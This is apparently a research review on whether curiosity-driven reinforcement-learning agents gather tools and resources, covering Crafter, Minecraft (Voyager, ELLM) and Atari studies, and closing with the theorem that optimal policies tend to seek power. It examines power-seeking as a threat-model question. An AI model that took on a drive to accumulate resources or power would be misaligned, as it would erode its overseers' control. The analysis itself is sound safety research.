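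These returns are also less reliable than they look. Hafner's paper describes them as covering the episodes in the last 100,000 steps, but the released script uses only one episode from each of the ten runs. The random agent's return of 2.1 fits the script better. This agent never learns, and it averaged 2.28 achievements per episode over all of training, so its expected return is about 1.4 at any stage. An average of ten episodes could plausibly reach 2.1, but an average of hundreds or thousands would be very unlikely to.

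The paper gives no average episode lengths for the reward-free agents, although the code records the length of every episode. The rules still imply rough upper limits. An agent that stays awake and never drinks dies after about 340 steps, even if nothing attacks it. One that drinks enough but never eats dies after about 400. Sleep halves the rate of hunger, but the player can sleep only about a quarter of the time, which raises the second limit to somewhat under 500.

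All three agents ate a cow in fewer than 1% of episodes, and their rates for eating plants round to zero. About 99% of their episodes must therefore have ended within 500 steps, although the game allows 10,000. Of the 100 human games that Hafner recorded, 80 averaged 600 steps. In the longest, the player survived for 2,777 steps, drank 141 times, and ate 11 cows and 6 plants.

Below that limit, the two reward-free agents may still have lived longer than the random agent. They drank in about half of their episodes, while the random agent drank in fewer than one in ten. But an episode counts if the agent drinks just once, which restores only one of nine water points, and an agent has to drink about every 20 steps to keep its water level steady. Hafner describes Plan2Explore as foraging for food to survive longer, but it ate too rarely for food to have added much to its average lifespan.

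Even task reward doesn't reliably teach an agent to stay alive in Crafter. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes an expert agent trained to unlock achievements. Without a penalty for dying, its episodes ended early once it could unlock nothing more. With a penalty, it lived longer and scored substantially higher, because it had time to find diamonds and wait for crops to ripen. The agent trained without the penalty would also have benefited from living longer, but it hadn't learned to do so.

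## Minecraft: new views, new items and goals set by language models

What an agent acquires in Minecraft depends heavily on whether its goals concern new images, particular objects or new kinds of item.

### Collecting wood in Treechop

Matusch and colleagues compared intrinsic rewards without training a separate agent on each one. They recorded what seven kinds of agent saw and did, then calculated each agent's task reward and its scores on several intrinsic measures. One kind did nothing, one chose random actions, and one used PPO to learn from the task reward. The other four used either RND or the prediction-error method ICM, each with and without the task reward.

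All seven agents played three Atari games, for a total of 2.1 billion steps. The researchers left out both versions of ICM in Minecraft's Treechop task, where runs lasted only 12 million steps. In Treechop, the agent has an axe and can walk around and break blocks, but it can't craft anything, so wood doesn't lead to better tools as it does in Crafter.

Reward-free RND collected 0.0013 blocks of wood per step (about one every 770 steps), compared with 0.0012 (about one every 830) for random actions. Because these rates are rounded, RND's real lead could be from almost nothing to 17%. The lead could also be due to chance, since only one figure was published for each agent.

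This is only weak evidence that novelty doesn't lead agents to gather wood, because PPO trained with a reward for wood also reached only 0.0012, and RND with both rewards reached 0.0011. Matusch and colleagues attribute the low rates to the short runs, and evidently agents didn't have time to learn to chop trees even when wood earned a reward.

The random agent also had the highest input entropy, at 16.2 compared with 14.8 for reward-free RND. Input entropy is the entropy of the distribution of game images an agent visits, with each image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Matusch and colleagues suggest that moving the camera at random produces many images that look different.

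The random agent's score is close to the maximum. An agent that saw a different image at each of 12 million steps would have an entropy of $\log 12{,}000{,}000 \approx 16.3$. An entropy of 16.2 is equivalent to about 11 million equally common images, and 14.8 to about 2.7 million. Even with the images shrunk, nearly every step of the random agent's run counted as a new state, so collecting wood could hardly have raised its coverage further.

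RND scored 0.29 on one-step empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's action reveals about the next image, while the random agent scored 0.08. But this estimate is zero for any image that occurs only once, since a single example can't show whether another action would have led to a different next image. The random agent rarely saw the same image twice, so its low score may result from how empowerment was estimated rather than from having less control.

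### The same measures in Atari

In the Atari games, the runs were long enough for reward-free agents to differ clearly from random play. The table gives each agent's average task reward per step, with its input entropy in brackets.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft Treechop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 (0.0) | 0 (6.7) | 0 (1.9) | 0 (9.4) |
| Random actions | 0.0071 (7.9) | 0.1546 (12.4) | 0.0003 (7.2) | 0.0012 (16.2) |
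| ICM, no task reward | 0.0695 (16.2) | 0.1789 (16.7) | 0.0000 (7.9) | – |
| RND, no task reward | 0.0786 (16.0) | 0.1424 (17.0) | 0.2163 (8.4) | 0.0013 (14.8) |
| PPO, task reward | 0.0576 (15.1) | 0.7638 (12.7) | 0.0003 (7.2) | 0.0012 (15.4) |
| ICM, both rewards | 0.1302 (16.6) | 1.7379 (14.6) | 1.0620 (7.1) | – |
| RND, both rewards | 0.0743 (15.0) | 1.0993 (15.7) | 4.2374 (7.5) | 0.0011 (15.1) |

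In Montezuma's Revenge, reward-free RND scored about 700 times as much per step as the random agent, which fits its success at fetching keys in other experiments. If a key is worth 100 points, RND earned the equivalent of one key every 460 steps, and the random agent one every 330,000. The agent has to reach new rooms to get new views, whereas in Treechop it can turn the camera.

In Montezuma's Revenge, reward-free ICM had higher input entropy than the random agent, equivalent to seeing about twice as many images. But its score rounds to zero, so it can't have regularly picked up even the first key.

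Similarly, greater coverage clearly didn't make RND or ICM good at Seaquest. The player controls a submarine, fights off sharks and other submarines, and picks up divers to bring them to the surface. RND's input entropy was equivalent to seeing nearly 100 times as many images as the random agent, yet it scored 8% less. ICM scored 16% more than the random agent, while PPO scored about five times as much. The score combines points for fighting and rescuing, so it doesn't show how many divers each agent picked up.

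Across all 26 combinations of agent and game, input entropy correlated with task reward at 0.54 and with human similarity at 0.89. Human similarity is the number of distinct shrunken images that both the agent and recorded human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be a better guide than typical task rewards for building agents that behave like people. But an agent can see many of the same images as a person without collecting the same items.

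Including the inactive agents also makes the correlations look stronger. In Minecraft alone, the correlation between input entropy and task reward is 0.98, almost entirely because of the gap between the inactive agent and the other four. Without the inactive agent, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.2. Matusch and colleagues caution that the correlations within single games aren't statistically significant.

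### Goals about a pickaxe and a cart

An agent can avoid the problem of endless new views if its goals are about objects instead of images. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that set their own goals, try to reach them, and reuse what they learn from each attempt when they pursue other goals.

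One of their tests is Minecraft Mountain Cart, a small arena in which each episode lasts 40 steps, or ten seconds. The agent starts at one end and has to avoid water holes, which it can't escape. It may find a shovel, which has no use, or a pickaxe, which can break five diamond blocks. A cart on rails is behind the blocks. The agent has to keep pushing the cart along the track to get it all the way up a slope.

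At each step, the agent receives 18 numbers rather than the game's images. The numbers give the positions of the agent, the shovel, the pickaxe, the cart and three flowers the agent can't affect, and whether each block is intact. The outcome of an episode is the same set of numbers, recorded at the end. Forestier and colleagues divide them into goal spaces, one for each object, except that the blocks share one.

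To explore, the agent chooses a goal space and a random target $g$ in it, such as having the pickaxe at a certain spot. It looks up the stored behaviour whose outcome came closest to that target, changes it slightly at random, tries it and stores the new outcome. With $o$ for the object's final state, the agent scores the attempt by

$$f_g = -\|o-g\|$$

The intrinsic reward is learning progress, the improvement in this score compared with the most similar earlier goal. If the pickaxe ended up 0.3 units from its target on the earlier goal and now ends up 0.1 units away, the progress is 0.2. The agent picks an object at random a fifth of the time and otherwise favours the objects on which it is making the most progress. Progress on the pickaxe must fall to zero once the agent has learned to take it to every target it can reach, so this reward, like a novelty bonus, gives the agent no lasting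 reason to hold a pickaxe.

Randomly chosen behaviours moved the pickaxe in about one episode in 2,500, broke a block in about one in 400,000, and never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. An agent that set its own goals did much better. It found the pickaxe in about 10% of episodes when trying to reach different positions. Each object then made the next much easier to discover. The agent broke blocks in about 1% of episodes while pursuing pickaxe goals, and moved the cart in about 8% while pursuing block goals.

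The table shows how much of each goal space agents had explored after 40,000 episodes, as medians over at least 20 runs. For the pickaxe and shovel, it gives the percentage of map cells where the item ended up at least once. For the blocks, it gives the percentage of the 32 possible combinations of broken and intact blocks that agents produced. For the cart, it gives the number of distinct outcomes.

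| How the agent chose what to try | Shovel (%) | Pickaxe (%) | Blocks (%) | Cart outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Goals for the cart only | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Goals for all objects at once | 11 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Goals for one object, chosen at random | 27 | 35 | 77 | 162 |
| Goals for the object with most progress | 34 | 45 | 84 | 360 |
| Sequence of objects set by the researchers | 37 | 51 | 100 | 787 |

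Agents needed the pickaxe to reach the cart, and those that set goals only for the cart never moved it. This supports the idea that seeking varied outcomes can lead an agent to a tool it would not find by pursuing a distant goal directly. In a later test, the agents guided by learning progress could bring the pickaxe to 45% of randomly chosen targets, some of which were unreachable, and the cart to 11%.

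However, these agents had goals that named the pickaxe, so they would have had a reason to move it around even if it had broken nothing. They moved the useless shovel to about three quarters as many places as the pickaxe. The shovel resembles the trinket in the earlier worked example, which is worth picking up only because the state description includes it. The description also included the flowers, but the agents made no progress on them and so earned no reward.

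Forestier and colleagues also helped the agents retain their ability to reach tools. When an agent changed a stored behaviour, it altered only the part after the target object first moved. An agent that had learned to reach the pickaxe could therefore try new uses for it without forgetting how to get it. Agents that set goals for all objects at once lacked this protection, so the separate goal spaces may not fully explain why they did worse than the better agents.

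### Skills learned from images and recordings

Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft*, say that intrinsically motivated agents in general aim "to gain resources and influence", but their own agents learned only to travel to different parts of a map. They recorded random play, sorted the images into ten groups, and trained an agent to seek views from a specified group. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever its current view matched that group better than any other.

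This worked fairly well on a simple map of nine areas with different floors. On a realistic map, one group of images covered much of the terrain, so the agent could earn reward in many places without learning to go to a particular place. Nieto and colleagues solved this by adding the agent's coordinates to the image. At least six of the ten skills then looked useful for later tasks, but all of them consisted of going to a place.

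These skills involved no items, which is unsurprising because the description contained views and coordinates but no inventory, and the groups came from random play, which would rarely have included anything like making a tool. Nieto and colleagues relied on random play because they considered even exploring complex 3D worlds an unsolved problem. Their result therefore doesn't show what an agent would have learned if it had first discovered how to craft.

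More recent work has found richer skills in Minecraft by starting from recorded play. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) divides recordings into reusable skills and works out how simple skills combine into larger ones. Its Minecraft data consists of 500 episodes in which an agent pretrained on Minecraft videos collected two blocks of stone. The method needs no labels or rewards, but the researchers chose successful episodes and stopped each one when the agent had its stone. The resulting skills, including any tool use, were already in the recordings.

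*Open World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstration Videos* (2025) divides long gameplay videos into separate skills. It uses a network to predict the player's next action, and treats a sharp rise in prediction error as a sign that the player has started doing something else. Prediction-error curiosity uses a similar error to reward an agent for finding something new, but this method uses it only to divide recorded gameplay.

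### Voyager and the search for new items

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can supply knowledge about a game without any recordings of the game. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose and carry out goals in Minecraft. Its agent obtained 63 kinds of item, far more than the reward-free agents in Crafter could have encountered.

Voyager works in a loop. GPT-4 receives a written description of the agent's surroundings, its inventory and the tasks it has completed or failed, and proposes the next task. It then writes a short program to carry out the task. If the program fails, GPT-4 gets the error messages and can try again, for up to four rounds. Another copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. Successful programs go into a library, where later programs can use them. GPT-4 doesn't change during the game and isn't trained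 with an intrinsic reward, so Voyager isn't a reward-free agent in the sense used so far.

The agent found 63 kinds of item within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tested. On average it made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs. AutoGPT, the strongest of the other agents, took 92, 94 and 135 rounds to make its first wooden, stone and iron tools and never made a diamond one.

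This is weaker evidence than it looks that a search for variety leads to tools, because the prompt also asks for gathering and upgrading. It gives GPT-4 the ultimate goal "to discover as many diverse things as possible", but it also instructs the agent to "look for rare resources, upgrade my equipment and tools using better materials". It asks GPT-4 to suggest putting on better armour when some is available, and its example of a good answer is to chop down a tree for wood.

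Wang and colleagues also chose how much of the agent's inventory to show GPT-4. At first they listed only important items such as logs, planks, coal, pickaxes and axes, and they showed the full inventory after the agent had completed seven tasks. Their prompt ruled out building shelters and planting, partly to keep the agent moving and partly because such tasks were hard to check from text. With different instructions, the agent might therefore have pursued tools less or safety more.

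GPT-4's programs could call ready-made functions for finding and mining a type of block, crafting a named item, smelting ore or fighting a monster. One call to the crafting function could replace a long sequence of key presses that an agent working from images would have to learn. For this reason, Wang and colleagues consider a direct comparison with such agents unfair.

The most useful test of the role of goals replaced the tasks GPT-4 chose with tasks chosen at random. The number of different items the agent obtained fell by 93%, to about four. Wang and colleagues explain that some tasks are too difficult when attempted in the wrong order. The agent therefore depended on GPT-4 to choose tasks that were possible with what it already had, and varied goals weren't enough even with the same programming ability.

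GPT-4 could do this because its training data included text about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues say it already understood the game's rules well, and they gave the agent access to a Minecraft wiki. GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, such as proposing a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, or trying to use cobblestone as fuel. It seems to have assumed that copper swords existed because tools and weapons come in several other materials. An agent that learned about items only from experience would have had no reason to propose a copper sword.

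Voyager's item count measures how many different items the agent collects, so an agent that picks up one log and one piece of coal scores higher than one that collects a thousand logs. The prompt also discourages repetition except where more resources would help with a harder task. Voyager's results are therefore not evidence that language models tend to stockpile.

### Suggested goals in Crafter

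In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gave language models a smaller role, so their method, ELLM, is more comparable to ordinary exploration. A language model suggests goals, but the agent has to learn how to reach them through reinforcement learning.

At each step in Crafter, a program describes in words what the agent can see, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry or otherwise in need. A language model called Codex reads this and lists things to do, such as chopping a tree. Another program writes a caption $c$ for what the agent has just done. A text encoder $E$ turns the caption and each suggestion $g_i$ into lists of numbers, and the agent's reward is their best match:

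$$r = \max_i \cos\big(E(c),E(g_i)\big)$$

The agent gets this reward only if the match exceeds a threshold, and only once per episode for each goal. It learns without the game's own reward, but the goals and captions refer directly to trees, tables and tools.

ELLM agents unlocked about six of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode, while agents that used RND or APT averaged fewer than three. An agent that Du and colleagues rewarded for every sensible goal possible in its situation unlocked about nine.

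Some of this gap comes from a change Du and colleagues made to the game. They replaced its single action for interacting with things with verb-noun combinations, which increased the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones such as drinking a tree. They wanted to see whether a language model could narrow the choice to reasonable actions, so the test favours an agent that already knows which actions are reasonable. They also made fights easier and reduced the materials needed for a table, but the methods ranked in the same order without those two changes.

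Du and colleagues trained an agent with a hand-coded reward for each new combination of verb and noun, sensible or not, that it tried in front of the right object. It averaged fewer than three achievements, while the agent whose hand-coded reward covered only sensible goals averaged nine. Both rewards favoured variety and relied on a description that already distinguished trees, tables and tools, so most of the difference came from deciding in advance which actions were worth trying.

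About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible. The rest included making a table without wood and mining grass. The prompt had also given Codex examples, such as chopping a tree and placing a plant, which covered six of the ten kinds of sensible action the agent was rewarded for. In a preliminary test with only two example goals, the agent explored about as well, but that prompt told Codex to use its knowledge of Minecraft.

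ELLM's higher average doesn't mean that its agents got further up the tool chain. An agent can unlock more than six achievements without making any tool, for example by gathering wood and saplings, placing a table, planting, drinking, eating and sleeping. ELLM's agents usually learned to place tables and attack cows, but typically didn't learn to make wooden swords. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent needs to collect stone. RND, by contrast, occasionally made a pickaxe in Hafner's original version of the game.

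When the agents later practised specific tasks, none of the methods succeeded at mining stone with a reward for the final step alone, so Du and colleagues had to add rewards for the intermediate steps. The language model had helped the agents explore more of what Crafter offers near the start, but a single missing suggestion could keep them from reaching the next stage.

A better test of whether variety alone leads to tools would use a game whose items and recipes the language model had never read about. Du and colleagues cite research in which people explored video games much less effectively when objects lost their familiar meanings. If an agent guided by a language model stopped making tools after the names and recipes changed, prior knowledge would more likely explain its earlier success. If it learned the new tool chain from experience, that would be better evidence of a link between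 seeking variety and acquiring tools.

ELLM also gives an agent little reason to collect more of the same material, because it rewards each goal only once per episode. The agent earns a reward for chopping its first tree but nothing for the next three. Du and colleagues included chopping four trees in a row among their later tasks partly because they expected the exploration reward to discourage it.

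## How state descriptions and game rules shape what agents acquire

Reward-free agents fetch keys in Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally make a pickaxe in Crafter, but in Treechop they collect hardly more wood than random agents do. One possible explanation, which assumes no tendency to gather resources, is that agents gather items only when their novelty measure takes items into account, no source of randomness provides easier novelty, and the game requires items to reach new content.

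### What the novelty measure registers

Crafter includes the player's inventory in the image the agent sees, so picking up a new item produces new images wherever the agent goes. A novelty bonus computed from images can therefore reward the agent even if the item is useless.

The effect may be small, though. The image is 64 pixels wide and shows nine map cells across, so an icon the size of a cell takes up about 7 by 7 pixels, or 1.2% of the picture. A single step shifts the whole terrain view. If the bonus only compared pixels, walking to a new lake would be rewarded far more than picking up a first log.

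*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (OpenAI, 2019) gives clearer evidence that the state description matters. In its main experiments, teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes. For comparison, other agents played no game and earned only a novelty bonus based on visit counts. These agents moved the boxes most when the bonus counted only the boxes' two-dimensional positions. They moved the boxes much less when it also counted rotation and velocity, or everything the agents observed. RND did slightly better than counts on the full observation.

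A more detailed state description can lead an agent to move objects less. Suppose a box can be in 100 positions. Adding eight directions and three speeds to the description gives the box 2,400 possible states, 24 for each position, so the agent can now earn bonuses by turning the box on the spot. If the description also includes the agent's own position and speed, the agent can earn bonuses without touching the box.

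OpenAI's summary of the work, *Emergent tool use*, calls the state representation the main choice to tune in this kind of exploration. It says the exploring agents moved objects around seemingly without direction, while the hide-and-seek players built shelters.

The comparison is imperfect because the version with the full observation had one to three agents and the others had one. It is also better evidence about useless items than about tools, because without an opponent to hide from, an agent gains little from moving a box except a new box position. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents would ignore a box they needed to reach somewhere new.

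Mohamed and colleagues varied the state description in a more recent experiment with a simulated robot arm and a cube. Their method, C-TeC, used the robot's complete state in one version and only the cube's position in the other. They measured exploration by counting the different positions in which each agent put the cube. C-TeC beat RND, ICM and APT in both versions, so its advantage over them did not depend on limiting the description to the cube. But the study compared methods rather than descriptions, and moving the cube did not give the arm access to anything else.

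A narrower state description isn't always better. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang et al., 2022) tested different descriptions in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks with randomly generated levels. The agents received task reward plus a novelty bonus from NovelD, a method that gives the bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode.

When NovelD counted the agent's position, it solved a task with several rooms but failed one called Freeze, and the results reversed when it counted the game's text messages instead. It failed both tasks when it counted the full observation, which included a clock. The clock made every moment look like a first visit, so the restriction to first visits no longer had any effect.

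Henaff and colleagues responded with E3B, which learns its features by predicting the agent's actions and set a new record across 16 MiniHack tasks. This partly answers the sceptic, since researchers don't always have to pick out the important objects by hand. But these features need only contain what helps identify the agent's last action, and the number of keys the agent carries may not help much with this.

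### Counting keys in Montezuma's Revenge

*Never Give Up* (2020) comes close to testing what happens when the novelty measure leaves out the inventory. Besides RND's bonus, the method gives one for states that differ from other recent states, normally comparing them using features trained to predict the agent's actions. To find out what these features contain, the researchers trained a simple classifier on them in Montezuma's Revenge. It identified the room with an error rate slightly above 20%, compared with 96% for guessing, and located the player fairly well.

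They then replaced the learned features with a short description of the player's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held. They also cleared the agent's memory only every three episodes, so that repeating the first episode's route would earn less in the second and third.

With this description, the agent used a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes. It averaged 14,660 points in the first and 34,040 in the third, when it explored more than 30 rooms and consistently reached the second level. Reaching that level required saving two keys, which RND agents rarely did. The researchers did not see this variation with learned features, and they suggest that these features represented the number of keys too weakly.

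This is the strongest evidence here that the state description affects how an agent manages its items. It is weaker evidence about reward-free behaviour because the agents received the game score. The longer memory rewarded them for trying something different from the previous episode, and they hadn't tried saving keys, so the result doesn't suggest that agents like to hold keys.

The same study also provides some evidence against the sceptic's view. Without the game score, an agent with the learned features still averaged about 3,400 points. It had to leave the locked first room to score that much, so it almost certainly fetched keys, even though its features seem to have represented them poorly. Agents with the hand-picked description, also without the game score, explored more than 20 rooms.

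That fits the earlier calculation, in which a useful tool attracts an agent even when the agent's state description leaves out the inventory. However, the test is confounded because the RND part of the bonus still used the game image, which shows the keys.

### Seeking variety without gathering

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* shows how an agent can pursue variety by its own measure but score poorly on a different one. The researchers described each moment in Crafter by the object in front of the player, the inventory and any increase in health, food, water or energy. They left out movement because they wanted to measure attempts to affect the world.

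By this measure, APT had lower entropy than both NovelD and an agent trained on achievements, even though only APT was rewarded for state entropy. APT may have increased variety in features that had little to do with items, or it may have learned badly.

The choice of measure also affects the study's results on people. Players with higher entropy tended to unlock more achievements, but some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because collecting an item changes the inventory and can also unlock an achievement. The researchers acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the state description, which they chose to capture what players notice and control. That choice is reasonable for studying human exploration, but it makes the inventory important from the start.

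### Novelty from randomness

In their large curiosity study, Burda and colleagues built a version of the noisy-TV thought experiment. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a point for reaching a goal in the room farthest away. It could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing, and it received a prediction-error bonus along the way. Agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never found the goal.

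The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. The agent could keep producing unpredictable images without going anywhere. With 30 equally likely channels, even a perfect model would have an average surprise of $\log 30 \approx 3.4$ per switch.

Inverse-dynamics features didn't solve the problem. The agent chose when to change the channel, so a sudden change on the screen would help identify its last action, and training would favor features that retained information about the television.

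An agent that maximises coverage could have the same problem, even though it doesn't use prediction errors. Suppose each of the nine rooms offers 100 views. An agent that covers them evenly spends 11% of its time in each room. If one room has a television with 30 channels and the state description includes the picture on the screen, that room has 3,000 states and the other eight have 800 in total. The agent should then spend 79% of its time in the room with the television. It would reach high coverage by switching channels, without needing any items.

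Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in that study's games, but it explains why the prediction-error agent kept crossing between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where randomly repeated actions made the crossing unpredictable. That agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye, where the prediction-error agent averaged 33 points, RND 8,666 and the agent without a bonus 105.

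These cases show that an agent can find endless novelty without gathering, much as the random agent in Treechop got new images by turning the camera. They are weaker evidence that successful gathering is an artifact, since randomness can explain why some agents stop acquiring items but not why others start. RND fetched keys in the same game with the same repeated actions, and Mohamed and colleagues report that noise did not affect C-TeC in their own noisy-TV test.

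### New content behind skill and items

Burda and colleagues compare game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners. They argue that if a designer puts something new behind each obstacle to keep players going, an agent that seeks new images will learn to get past the obstacles and will often earn points on the way.

Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme example, because 96% of the views in its first level would be behind the first locked door if all 24 rooms offered equal numbers of them. An agent that maximises coverage would therefore have to fetch the key even if its state description left out the inventory.

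A wooden pickaxe lets the player dig into Crafter's mountains and collect stone, but the player can reach much of the map, including grassland and forests, without any tools. This may help explain why RND learned to fetch keys in Montezuma's Revenge but rarely made a pickaxe in Crafter. Training length could also explain the difference, since the Montezuma's Revenge agents trained for nearly two billion frames and the Crafter agents for only a million steps.

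Crafter's maps are random, but its technology tree is the same in every world, so the designer still influences what agents acquire. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* describes the achievements as marking every meaningful change that the player can control. If so, an agent that tries to cause many different changes will unlock achievements almost by definition.

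Burda and colleagues offered the designer argument to explain their results but did not test it. Their experiments include some evidence that curious agents can learn useful behaviour without levels or locked doors. They gave one agent a paddle and two balls, and it learned to intercept and hit the balls. Another agent controlled a four-legged robot and learned to do something like walking.

People built those environments too, but they did not lay out a series of new places for the agent to find, so curiosity can lead to skilled behaviour without such a design. However, neither agent had anything to collect, so the experiments don't show that curiosity leads to acquisition.

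A better reply is that gates are common outside games. A person needs a ladder to get onto a roof, a boat to reach an island and fuel to drive across a desert. Game designers did not invent this connection between having things and reaching places, but they can change how much lies behind each gate and how soon the agent finds it. In a large open world, such as the earlier example with 10,000 cells, a tool may open too few places to attract an agent.

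### Rules that make items cheap

Some of Crafter's rules make acquisition easier than it would be in most real settings. Hafner gives each tool its own action, so an agent that has the materials and is standing near a table can make the tool in one step. An agent choosing randomly among the 17 actions would pick the right one about once in 17 attempts. If crafting required three particular actions in a row, the same agent would succeed about once in 4,913 attempts.

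Tools also stay in the inventory and never wear out under Hafner's rules, so one pickaxe lasts a whole life. This makes a tool more valuable but may reduce gathering. If pickaxes broke after 20 stones, an agent that kept looking for stone would have to keep collecting wood. Crafter's materials are closer to this breakable pickaxe, because the player uses them up when building and crafting.

Carrying items has no penalty either. The game has no weight rule, so a loaded player moves as fast as an empty-handed one. An agent therefore has no reason to put down a tool it has finished with. If agents kept their pickaxes until they died, this would show very little about whether they valued the tools.

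The agent in Crafter also has no rivals for resources. Zombies and skeletons attack it, but they don't collect wood or steal tools. Rivals could discourage gathering by taking what the agent collects, or they could encourage the agent to take things early and guard them. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, competition led agents to build shelters from boxes, but those agents were rewarded for winning, so their behaviour doesn't show how a reward-free agent would respond to rivals.

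Other rules in Crafter, such as hunger, thirst and the loss of the inventory at death, make acquisition harder. RND made a wooden pickaxe in only one episode in 40. Easy crafting and free storage aren't enough to make agents gather much, although harsher rules would probably make them gather even less.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table lists five experiments on which the two readings differ. "General drift" means that agents in many environments acquire and keep useful things because having them leaves more states within reach. "Specific causes" means that the state description, the bonus and the game's rules explain what agents gather.

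| Test | Prediction of general drift | Prediction of specific causes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless item | Agents strongly prefer a useful item to a useless one | Agents take both if the bonus registers both | Partial: agents in Minecraft Mountain Cart also moved a useless shovel |
| Hidden inventory | Agents still gather and keep useful items | Agents gather only items that soon lead to new views | Partial: *Never Give Up* agents fetched keys with features that seem to represent them poorly |
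| Consumable key | Agents save spare keys | Agents use keys at the first door unless the bonus favours another choice | Partial: RND rarely saved keys, while *Never Give Up* did when its features included the key count |
| Cost of carrying | Agents accept some cost to keep a useful tool for later | Agents drop a tool once it stops leading to anything new | No direct test in the experiments above |
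| Fixed or new map after death | Agents protect themselves and their tools on both | Agents take more risks when death leads to an interesting new map | Indirect: Atari restarts on familiar ground and Crafter on a new map, but the games differ in many other ways |

The partial results mostly favour specific causes. However, the Mountain Cart agents had goals that named the shovel, and the equal rates of swords and pickaxes in Crafter don't test a useless item, because a sword is useful in fights.

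The hidden-inventory test should remove the inventory from the novelty bonus but keep it in the observations the agent uses to choose actions. Otherwise, the agent may fail to use a pickaxe because it can't tell whether it has one, which would make the result hard to interpret. The test should also vary how much area the tool opens up. Both readings can explain agents fetching a hidden tool only when it opens a large area nearby. General drift would have more support if agents also kept tools that had no immediate use but could open many different places later.

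A penalty for carrying items would be easy to add to Crafter, for example by making a loaded player lose food faster. Researchers could raise the penalty gradually from zero until agents stopped keeping the tool. They would need to repeat this with a useless item, because an agent might keep either one simply because it hasn't learned how to drop it.

The test with fixed and new maps also has to control for how much past experience the bonus uses. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compares bonuses based on all of training with bonuses that reset each episode. The two types succeeded in different kinds of changing environment, and multiplying them worked more reliably across tasks. Henaff and colleagues likewise found that three exploration methods failed in a randomly generated grid world without their counts of visits within an episode.

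Whether the novelty bonus resets after each death could strongly affect tool-making. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ that counts across all of training, the thousandth pickaxe earns about 0.03. If the count resets after each death, the first pickaxe in every life earns 1. The agent is then rewarded throughout training for making one pickaxe per life, which could look like a preference for having tools. Resetting the count isn't enough on its own, since E3B does this and still unlocked fewer achievements than C-TeC in reward-free Craftax-Classic. To separate the effect of the bonus's memory from that of the map, researchers would need to test both kinds of memory on both kinds of map.

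## Coverage, empowerment and the case for a general drift toward options

The best general argument that exploring agents will gather resources doesn't depend on game design. Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options, so an agent should tend to keep its options open whatever its goal is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this argument. It gives an example from Atari, where avoiding death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

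### A theorem about most rewards

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A reward function $R$ gives each state a fixed reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return the agent could get from state $s$ with discount factor $\gamma$. Power is then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

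Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

Suppose an agent can go left to a terminal state, which it can never leave, or right to a room with two states. In the room, it can stay in either state or move between them. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power in the terminal state is 1/2, the average of one draw. In the room it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

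Now suppose the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, and we assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. In four of the six possible assignments, the 3 is in the room, so the agent should go right. Swapping the terminal state's reward with the best one in the room turns each assignment where the terminal state is the better choice into one where the room is.

The theorem extends this swapping argument to larger environments. Its main condition is that the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left. This means we can swap pairs of states so that every pattern of visits available on the left becomes one available on the right. The agent must also have no other route into either region. Then, of all the ways to shuffle a set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour going right as going left.

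Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have the exact symmetry this requires. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, they need to compare only the states an agent can end up in, so the result covers many more cases. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible end points. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's score.

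The theorem doesn't directly cover gathering resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate them. They also show that an agent with a typical goal may do better by passing up power. In one small environment with random rewards, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions.

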